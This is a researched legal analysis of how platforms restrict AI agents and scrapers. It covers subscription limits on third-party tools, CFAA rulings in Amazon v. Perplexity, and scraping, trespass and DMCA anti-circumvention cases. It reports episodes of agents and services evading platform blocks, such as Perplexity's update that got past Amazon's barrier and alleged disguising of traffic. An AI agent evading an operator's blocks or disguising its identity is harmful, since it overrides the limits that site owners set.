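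An account holder who wins may still not recover what they lost. LinkedIn's terms exclude liability for lost business opportunities and cap other compensation at the fees paid or $1,000, which ConductAtlas reads as whichever is greater. If the exclusion holds, a consultant who loses $5,000 of work during a mistaken suspension gets nothing for it. Applicable law can override such clauses, but the account holder would have to argue that it does, which would probably cost close to the amount at stake.

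Businesses in the EU have had more protection. A 2019 regulation required online platforms to give business users reasons for restricting an account, and usually 30 days' notice before closing it. Larger platforms also had to provide an internal complaints system. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

### AI companies restrict their own subscribers

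Companies that sell agents for operating other firms' websites also restrict automation of their own services. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid access by bots and scripts unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from automatically extracting output from its services. Both companies sell API access, so their dispute with customers who automate the consumer services is mainly about price.

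A consumer subscription costs a fixed amount each month, while an API usually charges for each unit of text that the model reads or writes. Some third-party tools let people sign in with a subscription and use its allowance, which can be much cheaper than the API for heavy users. These tools include OpenCode, a coding tool, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

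In January 2026, Anthropic blocked tools that presented themselves as Claude Code, its own coding program. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said these tools produced unusual traffic without the technical data that Claude Code normally sends, which made it hard to help users who ran into limits or bans. Anthropic's automatic filters had banned some subscribers for using such tools, and Shihipar said the company was reversing those bans.

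Anthropic went further in April, when it stopped letting subscriptions cover third-party tools such as OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use these tools by paying for extra usage or using an API key. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said subscriptions weren't built for the way these tools use the service.

Suppose 100 people each pay a company $100 a month. If each uses $50 of computing, the company receives $10,000 and spends $5,000. If ten of them instead run agents all night and use $700 each, the company's costs rise to $11,500 and it loses money. The other 90 may also get slower service.

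Users objected that they had paid for an allowance and should be free to choose which program used it. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then locking out open-source ones. Anthropic already limited how much subscribers could use, which weakens the argument from cost. But companies may set such limits assuming that few customers will reach them, and that assumption is much less safe when an agent can run around the clock.

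Google's enforcement was harsher. In February 2026 it cut off subscribers who had used their logins for its coding tool, Antigravity, in OpenClaw. Some who were paying $250 a month complained on Google's developer forum that they had received no warning. Support staff told one subscriber that Google couldn't reverse the suspension. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, then said that the outside traffic had badly degraded the service for other customers. Public complaints seem to have achieved more than the support process, because he also acknowledged that some users hadn't known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access.

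In a similar case in April, Anthropic suspended Steinberger's account for suspicious activity. It restored the account within hours, after his post about the suspension had spread widely, but few account holders could attract that much attention.

OpenAI, by contrast, allowed people to use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode and OpenClaw. A provider can therefore support outside tools if it is willing to bear the cost, perhaps to win customers from a stricter rival. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise: subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for agents, including third-party ones. The credit addresses the cost of heavy use directly, without requiring customers to use Anthropic's own program.

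## Is it hacking when an agent acts in a user's account?

A user who breaks a platform's terms can lose their account, but breaking them isn't normally a crime. Accessing a computer without authorisation can be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also lets the computer's owner sue. A platform operator can sue under the Act even if the company it is suing never accepted its terms, which is why Amazon used it against the maker of a shopping agent.

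### What an operator has to prove

Under the part of the CFAA that matters most for agents, an operator who sues must show that the defendant:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- had no authorisation, or exceeded the access it was authorised to have
- obtained information as a result
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

The computer must also be "protected". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) traces that term to 1996, when Congress widened the law. The term covers any computer used in interstate commerce, so practically every commercial website qualifies. The information can be ordinary, such as a page of past orders.

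Loss can include the cost of investigating and responding to the access. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of an engineer's time would meet the $5,000 threshold. A large platform can easily spend that much responding to an agent with thousands of users, but would rarely spend it on one customer's script.

In most disputes about agents, the court therefore mainly has to decide who accessed the platform's computers and whose authorisation they needed.

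California has a similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which operators often add to a CFAA claim. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. It defines access more broadly than the CFAA, including causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions, and has no $5,000 minimum loss.

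### What earlier cases decided about permission

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in an official database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain the information and his reason for doing so didn't matter. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes the court's test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either is or isn't allowed to enter a system or a particular part of it.

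This helps account holders, because an author who may open a sales report by hand has a good argument that access is still authorized when a program opens it. But the Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether contracts and policies can too.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is much less favourable to agent providers. Power ran a website where people could manage several social network accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses.

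The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook told Power to stay out. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may turn that person away despite the friend's consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case. The Ninth Circuit also said that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA, so an operator needs to do more than publish a prohibition.

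*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) concerned a browser extension that collected information about advertisements. A federal trial court in California found that the extension's 2021 version didn't access Meta's servers, because it only copied material that Meta had already sent to the user's browser. A web agent does more than copy, since its clicks make the browser request new pages and submit orders. Other judges also don't have to follow a trial court's decision.

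### Amazon goes to court

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store. According to The Daily Perspective's *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026), Amazon gave five warnings, starting in November 2024, and put up a technical barrier in August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it.

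Amazon's lawyers then sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), dated 31 October, alleging that the company had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and was using its agents to intrude covertly. Perplexity responded with a blog post, "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal's summary, the post argued that an agent inherits the permissions of the user it works for.

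On 4 November, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and the CDAFA. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reported that the complaint accused Comet of presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon also objected that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was really worried about customers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon denied.

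On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The facts were much like those in *Power Ventures*, where a company also kept going after a clear refusal and a technical block. Chesney still thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

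The injunction never took effect, so Comet's users could keep shopping on Amazon. Chesney had given Perplexity a week to appeal, and two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order just before the week ended. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the suspension would last while the court considered the appeal.

*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a post on an internet law blog, criticised Chesney for applying the older cases without asking what was new about an agent. Power had its own business reasons for contacting its users' friends, but the post argued that Comet's Assistant acts as the user's delegate.

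### How the appeal court reasoned

On 4 August, three judges reversed Chesney's decision. The opinion by Judge Milan Smith never reaches the question of whose permission counts, because the judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. The argument has five steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person.
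2. To access a computer is to enter it, as the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren*.
3. The Assistant is a tool, so the Assistant can't be the person who enters.
4. The user's browser contacts Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers don't.
5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The fourth step depends on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks for batteries. The browser loads a page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as "click the second result." The Assistant clicks, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon. Every message between Perplexity and Amazon passes through the customer's computer.

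Step 3 does not settle whether Perplexity itself entered Amazon's system. The court cited a definition of "whoever" that includes companies, according to the passages quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Perplexity is therefore a "person" under the statute, and a person can enter a computer by using a tool. The judges recognised this and asked separately whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's system, and they concluded that the user was.

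That answer has to depend on more than the route the messages take. A criminal who controls a stranger's infected laptop may never contact the target directly either, yet it would be odd to say that the stranger broke in. The important difference is that Comet's user asked for the task and already had an account. It is harder to say how much of the work the user has to direct.

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they directed the Assistant inside protected accounts. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. The comparison works for a customer who picks a product and lets the software complete the checkout, but less well for one who asks for "a good birthday present for my sister", because the software then selects what to look at and perhaps what to buy. The judges declined to say how much control would make a developer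 the one accessing the site.

A three-judge panel normally can't overrule an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, so the judges had to distinguish *Power Ventures*. They observed that most of that opinion was about authorisation and hardly any of it about access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. *BrandTotal* wasn't a perfect match either, because the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

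The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges accepted that the CDAFA defines access more broadly but said that liability still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access. This is the weakest part of the decision, because if Perplexity's server chooses a click and sends the instruction, Perplexity arguably causes the resulting request, even if the user makes it.

### Lenity and the limits of the ruling

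The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in a civil suit under the CFAA because the same words also define a crime. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its customers might have committed a crime by helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using a browser.

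An injunction also depends on the harm to each side and the public interest. Amazon said the Assistant might not find the best price or product. The court considered this harm abstract and expected customers to blame the Assistant they had chosen rather than the store. It found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. It also said an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

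The decision is narrower than some headlines suggest. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and limited the holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon's store on the evidence so far. They didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 of loss, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other areas of law. In a footnote, they confirmed that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

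Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and new evidence could change that. The decision binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states. Courts elsewhere may still follow it because, according to Wilson Sonsini, it was the first by a federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA.

### Amazon's objections and the outside briefs

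Amazon had called Comet "a textbook violation" in its appeal brief (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). On 18 August, it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to decide how "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their secure systems (MediaPost, 2026, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*).

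A customer can consent to risks to their own account, but the operator has to deal with fraud, disputed orders and leaked data. A flaw in one popular agent could affect thousands of accounts at once. Customers can't easily judge that risk, and each has little reason to consider its effect on others. An operator might therefore reasonably want to keep out an agent it considers unsafe, even if many customers like it.

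Better evidence would have made this argument stronger. Amazon had alleged that private information went to Perplexity's servers, but the judges weren't persuaded that this created enough of a threat to justify an injunction. The argument also supports some power to exclude unsafe agents more than it supports using an anti-hacking law, because an operator could use that law just as easily against a safe agent that only ignored advertisements.

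Several trade associations filed amicus (friend-of-the-court) briefs. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon. The National Retail Federation and Airlines for America also took part. Their members run websites that agents visit, so they had an interest in how much control operators keep.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote a joint brief supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others wrote another. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that developers aren't liable for their users' access.

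In a separate article, EFF gives the example of researchers who create test accounts to find out whether a website shows different housing offers to people of different races. The company can ban the accounts. EFF argues that on Chesney's reading of the law, the company could also make the research criminal just by sending a letter. Companies could use the same power against tools that compare prices.

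The ruling gives these researchers less protection than EFF's argument might suggest. They operate their own accounts, so they are the ones who access the site. They still need authorisation, which *Power Ventures* still allows a website to revoke. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* calls the decision a win for independent journalism and research. The decision helps the developers of tools that run on users' computers, but it doesn't settle what users may do with those tools.

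### What has happened since

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. According to Constantin, Amazon says Perplexity told the judges something that the company's own servers contradicted.

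Amazon may mean that Perplexity's servers did contact its store directly. Proof of that would undermine the fourth step of the court's argument, which is central to the August decision, and Amazon could try to revive its hacking claims on better evidence. Proof of a smaller inaccuracy might embarrass Perplexity without changing the result. The amended complaint appears to be the latest major development in the case, so no court has yet tested the accusation.

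### Four arrangements the ruling may or may not cover

Most account holders don't use Comet to buy things on Amazon. The ruling may still help them, depending on who runs the browser and on whose behalf.

| Arrangement | Whose machine contacts the platform? | Does the August ruling cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent with a remote model | The user's | Probably, if the user directs the task |
| Hosted agent holding the user's session | The agent provider's | No |
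| Creator running their own script | The creator's | Only on who accesses the platform |
| Agency running local agents in clients' accounts | The agency's | It may protect the agent's developer, but not the agency |

Comet and extensions such as Claude in Chrome use **a local agent with a remote model**. If a podcaster asks such an agent to schedule an episode, then under the court's reasoning the podcaster, not the agent's provider, accesses the console.

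The provider has less protection if it makes more of the decisions itself. It is harder to call an agent the podcaster's tool if it publishes whenever the provider thinks the audience is largest, without a new instruction from the podcaster. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to find out how a particular agent interacts with their systems before deciding whether to sue.

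When a hosted agent holds the user's session, the provider's own servers send the requests, so the provider can't argue, as Perplexity did, that they come from the user's device. The provider also holds the cookie that opens the account, much as Power held its users' login details. The users' permission may be enough to authorise access at first. But if the platform tells the provider to stop and it continues, it faces a serious risk of liability under *Power Ventures*.

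A hosted provider can reply that the user is the one visiting the website. Someone who rents a computer in a data centre and browses from it is surely the visitor, and few people would accuse the data centre's owner of hacking. In *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a remote video recorder, an appeals court held that the customers who pressed the button made the recordings, even though the company owned the machines. A company that only rents out browsers could make this argument more convincingly than one whose model also chooses every click.

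In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman compares *Cablevision* with Ticketmaster's successful 2007 suit against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands it, RMG kept helping its customers after handing over the software, by relaying their purchase requests through network addresses connected to RMG. He expects courts to examine agent providers' actions in similar detail, with inconsistent results and expensive lawsuits.

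Under this distinction, a provider would face a much greater legal risk if the agent's browser ran in a data centre rather than on the user's own device, even if the model, customer, instruction and action were the same. Miller (2026) observes in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that developers now have a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own devices. Operators also find these agents the hardest to detect.

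When a creator runs their own script, there is no agent provider to sue. The creator wrote or installed the script, started it, and used their own computer and login. Under the August reasoning, the creator is the person who accesses the platform, but that doesn't settle whether the access is authorised.

The older cases help more. The platform gave the creator an account and lets them open the console, so they have permitted access. In *Van Buren*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose didn't make it unauthorised, and a creator can argue that using a forbidden method shouldn't either. Under *Power Ventures*, a breach of the terms isn't enough by itself to make access unauthorised. A script that uploads the creator's own episodes is therefore unlikely to be hacking while the account is open, although the platform may still close the account for it.

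The answer changes if the script goes somewhere the creator isn't allowed to go. A program that tries other customers' account numbers until one opens is entering a part of the system that was never available to the creator, even if the creator logged in properly first.

Suppose an agency runs a local agent on its office computers to manage fifty clients' shops. The agent's developer can argue that its position is the same as Perplexity's, since its own servers never contact the platforms. But the "user" in that argument is the agency, a company that counts as a person under the CFAA and whose own machines enter the clients' accounts.

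The agency therefore has to rely on its clients' permission. That may be enough until the platform tells the agency to stay out. After that, the agency's position closely resembles Power's, even if all fifty clients still consent, and regardless of whether employees or an AI agent do the work. The platform could also probably reach $5,000 in investigation costs more easily with fifty accounts than with one.

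An agency is in a much better position if it has an official team role than if it logs in with its clients' passwords. When a platform lets a client add the agency as a manager, it gives the agency its own permission to access the account. The platform's terms might still forbid agents, but the agency could then argue, like the creator with a script, that it had broken a rule about how to use valid access.

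### Is a user exposed once the platform says no?

The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who enters Amazon's computers. That makes the user the obvious person to sue. Goldman raises this problem and notes that the court said little about it beyond its footnote on terms of service.

For most users, the answer probably depends on what the platform has revoked. If it has banned an agent but left the account open, the user may still log in by hand. Amazon's popup to Muse's users, for example, objected only to the agent. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the customer is still authorized to access the account, whatever software they use. But the Supreme Court hasn't said whether a contract can take away that authorization, and no appeals court has decided the question for a customer who keeps using a banned agent.

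A technical block strengthens the operator's case. A user who dismisses a notice has ignored a rule, but if the platform then blocks the agent's session and the user deliberately gets around the block, the operator can argue that the user bypassed a barrier to access. The user can answer that they could have opened the same pages by hand. The August decision gives that answer some support, because the judges were so reluctant to expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But they used that concern to interpret "access", and they didn't hold that a user's own access is always authorised.

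A user is in a much worse position if the platform has closed their whole account. If the platform has told them to stay out and they return through a friend's account, the friend's consent probably won't help. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), where former employees used a current employee's login after the company had withdrawn their own access. Using an agent wouldn't change this result, because the user would still be the person entering.

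An operator that sued one customer for hacking would still have to prove $5,000 of loss. Prosecutors don't need to prove that loss for the basic offence, but in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people merely for breaking a website's terms. A customer who uses a banned agent on an open account is therefore more likely to lose the account than to face a hacking case. Agencies and hosted providers face greater risk, because a single letter from the platform can threaten their whole business.

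## What does the law on scraping add?

The August ruling went against Amazon on hacking but, as ZwillGen notes, contract, copyright and tort claims may still work. Courts developed much of the law on those claims in disputes about scraping, because a company that copies millions of pages is worth suing. These cases also matter to a podcaster or seller who copies almost nothing, because courts had to decide what makes a page public, what changes when a visitor logs in, how much load a server's owner must tolerate, and whether a bot barrier counts as a digital lock.

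### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff might be about to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in May 2017. hiQ sued two weeks later, and a federal judge in California ordered LinkedIn to let the copying continue during the case.

The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result, reasoning that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open. In both opinions, the court warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may use public data they don't own could create "information monopolies". McCarthy (2026) writes in *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* that the scraping industry took the case to mean that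 copying public pages was legal.

hiQ nevertheless lost. In autumn 2022 the trial judge ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement clearly prohibited scraping and fake accounts, and that hiQ had broken it. The decision left a good deal for trial, as Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022) explains. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, LinkedIn won outright on only one activity, hiQ's hiring of contractors to create fake accounts and collect data from behind the login.

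On the rest, hiQ could still argue that LinkedIn had waived its right to enforce the agreement. LinkedIn executives had attended conferences where hiQ discussed its reliance on scraping, according to Orrick (2022). A similar argument might help an author whose reporting tool Amazon has known about for years. It would be much weaker once Amazon had objected, and many contracts state that a delay in enforcing them isn't a waiver.

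The case settled before a jury could decide the waiver question. On 6 December 2022, hiQ Labs and LinkedIn filed a *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which the judge approved two days later. It entered a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, required hiQ to delete its LinkedIn data and the software built to collect or use that data, and banned hiQ from automated access "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". hiQ also accepted liability for trespass and conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) notes that these points set no precedent because the parties agreed to them between themselves.

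The April 2022 opinion therefore still helps people who read public pages, but it gives little help to someone whose agent works in a console, which is behind a login and requires the account holder to have accepted the contract.

### The Bright Data cases

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells data copied from websites, as well as tools for copying it. Meta and X sued it for breaking their terms, and courts ruled against both in 2024, for different reasons.

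Edward Chen, the judge in hiQ's case, also heard Meta's case against Bright Data. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted the terms, but Chen ruled that those terms governed only the "use" of Meta's services. Someone who reads public pages while logged out is not using the services in that sense, even if they also have an account. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. It pointed to Bright Data's tools for getting past CAPTCHAs, but those didn't prove that the company had accessed password-protected pages.

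Pattison and colleagues read the decision as affirming a boundary between public and private data. The decision also depended heavily on the wording of Meta's terms, which Meta has since changed to ban automated collection whether or not the visitor is logged in. A court would still have to decide whether a logged-out visitor had agreed to the new terms.

X's case raised a more basic objection to using contracts against copying. People who post on X keep the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, so X has no right under copyright law to stop others from copying them. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup held that X couldn't get that right through its terms of service, because X could then forbid copying that the posts' authors were happy to allow, or that copyright law permits as fair use. Federal copyright law therefore preempted (overrode) X's claims about copying and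 selling posts. Alsup later let X replead claims based on strain on its servers, which don't depend on who owns the posts.

Other judges may decide this question differently. In *hiQ*, Judge Chen treated LinkedIn's ban on scraping as an enforceable contract term, although LinkedIn doesn't own its members' profiles either.

*X v. Bright Data* gives a creator's agent only limited help. When an agent publishes an episode or changes a price, the operator is objecting to how someone used an account, which copyright law doesn't regulate. The argument fits better when an agent copies the creator's own posts from the platform. If the operator sued over the copying itself, the creator could reply that they had the right to copy their own posts, though the operator could still close the account.

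### How much load is too much?

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which in these cases means servers. An operator can bring it against someone it has no contract with.

The defendant in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) ran a website that combined listings from several auction sites. Its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of eBay's traffic. eBay objected and blocked the crawler's IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge continued through others. No evidence showed that the crawler had slowed the site down. The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because other companies might start doing the same if he allowed it, and their combined traffic could overload eBay.

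The California Supreme Court took a stricter view of what counts as trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over 21 months. Intel spent time trying to block them and complained of lost productivity. By four votes to three, the court held that this wasn't trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The majority accepted the eBay decision only as a case about threatened harm to eBay's system.

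Suppose a creator's agent sends 1,500 requests while publishing an episode on a platform that handles a billion requests a day, or 0.00015% of the day's traffic. About 10,000 creators would have to publish this way on the same day to reach 1.5%, and the platform would have received most of those requests anyway if they had published by hand. Under *Hamidi*, the operator would have almost no case against any one of these creators.

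A faulty agent that got stuck and sent 50 requests a second all day would make 4.3 million requests, or 0.43% of the platform's traffic. That is a smaller share than the 1.5% in the eBay case, but it might still slow down one part of the site. A provider with a million users is much closer to the position of Bidder's Edge, although it could argue that its users would otherwise have visited the site themselves.

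Operators still plead trespass. Reddit's suit against the AI company Anthropic includes the claim, according to a complaint Reddit filed against other companies (Reddit, 2025). Trespass won't help an operator whose real grievance is that an agent ignores advertisements. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), website owners complained that Google's app had covered part of their pages on people's phones and thought Google should have paid for the space, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary. The Ninth Circuit rejected their trespass claim because they had no property right in the copies on users' screens.

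### Is a bot barrier a copyright lock?

Operators have turned to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) because the CFAA is weak on public pages and contract claims are at risk of preemption. Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, mainly to stop people from breaking the encryption on films, music and software. Section 1201 bans bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to do so. Such a measure must require "information, or a process or a treatment, with the authority of the copyright owner", according to the definition quoted in Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*.

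This claim has several advantages for operators. McCarthy notes that some courts don't accept fair use as a defence to it, and that plaintiffs may not have to register the copyright first. The law also allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if a podcaster's agent unlawfully got past a barrier ten times a week for a year, damages would range from $104,000 to $1.3 million.

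A federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that crawling a site against its robots.txt instructions doesn't violate this part of the DMCA, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports. That makes sense, since a robots.txt file doesn't block a crawler.

The disputed cases involve SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025 to keep automated visitors out of its search results. It sends unfamiliar visitors a small program to run. An ordinary browser runs it without the user noticing, but software that sends huge numbers of queries usually fails to. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells data from Google's results and allegedly disguises its queries as human ones. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York in October 2025, alleging that they got around SearchGuard to copy Reddit posts from Google's results. Google sued SerpApi in California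 that December.

In July 2026 the two courts reached different results within eleven days.

In California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's case against SerpApi on 20 July. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives two reasons. Many results pages contain nothing copyrighted, so on those pages SearchGuard can't be controlling access to a copyrighted work. Other pages include a licensed picture, but Google hadn't shown that the picture's owner had authorised SearchGuard to protect it. A licence to display something doesn't by itself include permission to restrict access to it, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*. SerpApi had compared a licensed thumbnail to "a protected pebble on a beach" that couldn't give Google the whole shore, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge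 To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* (2026).

Google filed a new version of its complaint in August, with more about its licences. On 10 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge had dismissed that version too. The judge gave Google until 30 November to file another and said the case would otherwise end for good.

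The New York judge let most of Reddit's case proceed on 31 July. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). Unlike Google, Reddit had also described licence terms that required Google to protect Reddit's content, so the court could infer that SearchGuard had the necessary authority.

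The two judges disagreed less than the results suggest. Both held that someone who doesn't own the copyright can sue, and both thought the complaints adequately described circumvention. Gonzalez Rogers also accepted that a barrier needn't be aimed only at copyrighted material, according to Search Engine Journal. Much of the difference came from what each company could show about its licences. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that operators should write permission to use such barriers into their contracts.

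McCarthy thinks the whole theory is wrong. He argues that a lock controls who can see a work, whereas SearchGuard manages how visitors reach pages and how fast. If that counts as a lock, any website could add a trivial obstacle and use federal law to exclude competitors, researchers or accessibility tools. He is persuasive about the consequences, but the statute's wording gives him less support. On a literal reading, a browser that has to run a program before it can load a page is applying "a process" to gain access. Another California judge has ruled that a technical measure on YouTube can qualify even though anyone may watch the videos, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*.

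A stronger limit on the claim is that the copyright owner must not have authorized the access, which matters a great deal in a console. If a podcaster's agent opens the podcaster's own drafts, the podcaster owns the copyright and has consented. The operator would need to point to another work on the page, such as someone else's picture or the operator's own software.

Blizzard managed this in its case against MDY, the maker of the game-playing program Glider. The copyrighted work was the game world that players experienced while connected, and the Ninth Circuit didn't require Blizzard to prove that anyone had infringed its copyright. MDY was liable even though the players had paid for their accounts and could play by hand. A page of sales figures is much less obviously a creative work, but the case shows that permission to use an account may not include permission to defeat the platform's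 bot detection.

The ban on circumvention tools also creates a risk for agent providers that the August ruling on Comet doesn't remove. That ruling depended on whose computer accessed Amazon, but someone who supplies a circumvention tool can be liable without accessing anything. The ban covers only tools that are designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, or that have little other commercial purpose, so the provider of a general-purpose agent can argue that its product has many other uses. That defense would be weaker if the provider advertised the agent's ability to defeat bot checks.

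Users could also be liable. The New York judge allowed the claim against Perplexity because the company had allegedly run the searches itself and chosen how they worked. A creator who only asks an agent to upload an episode, and doesn't know that the agent met a barrier, is in a better legal position than one who configured the agent to get past it.

### Europe: databases and contracts

The EU gives databases a form of protection that the United States doesn't. Under a 1996 directive, a company that has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from extracting all or a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years and applies even if the data are plain facts, such as prices. It also covers repeated small extractions if together they conflict with the owner's normal use of the database or unreasonably damage the owner's interests. The UK kept a similar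 right after leaving the EU.

The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this right. In 2004 it held that only money spent on gathering existing data counts, not money spent creating data. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), about a search engine that copied job advertisements, it held that copying infringes the right only if it threatens the owner's chance of recovering its investment. An agent that downloads one author's sales figures is very unlikely to threaten that chance, but an agent provider that combined prices from every seller on a marketplace might.

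A contract can restrict scraping even when the database right doesn't protect the data. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison site, took flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that banned scraping for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. PR Aviation relied on a rule in the 1996 directive that contracts can't stop a lawful user from extracting insubstantial parts of a database. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the rule applies only to databases that the directive protects. Ryanair's database wasn't one of them, so Ryanair could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

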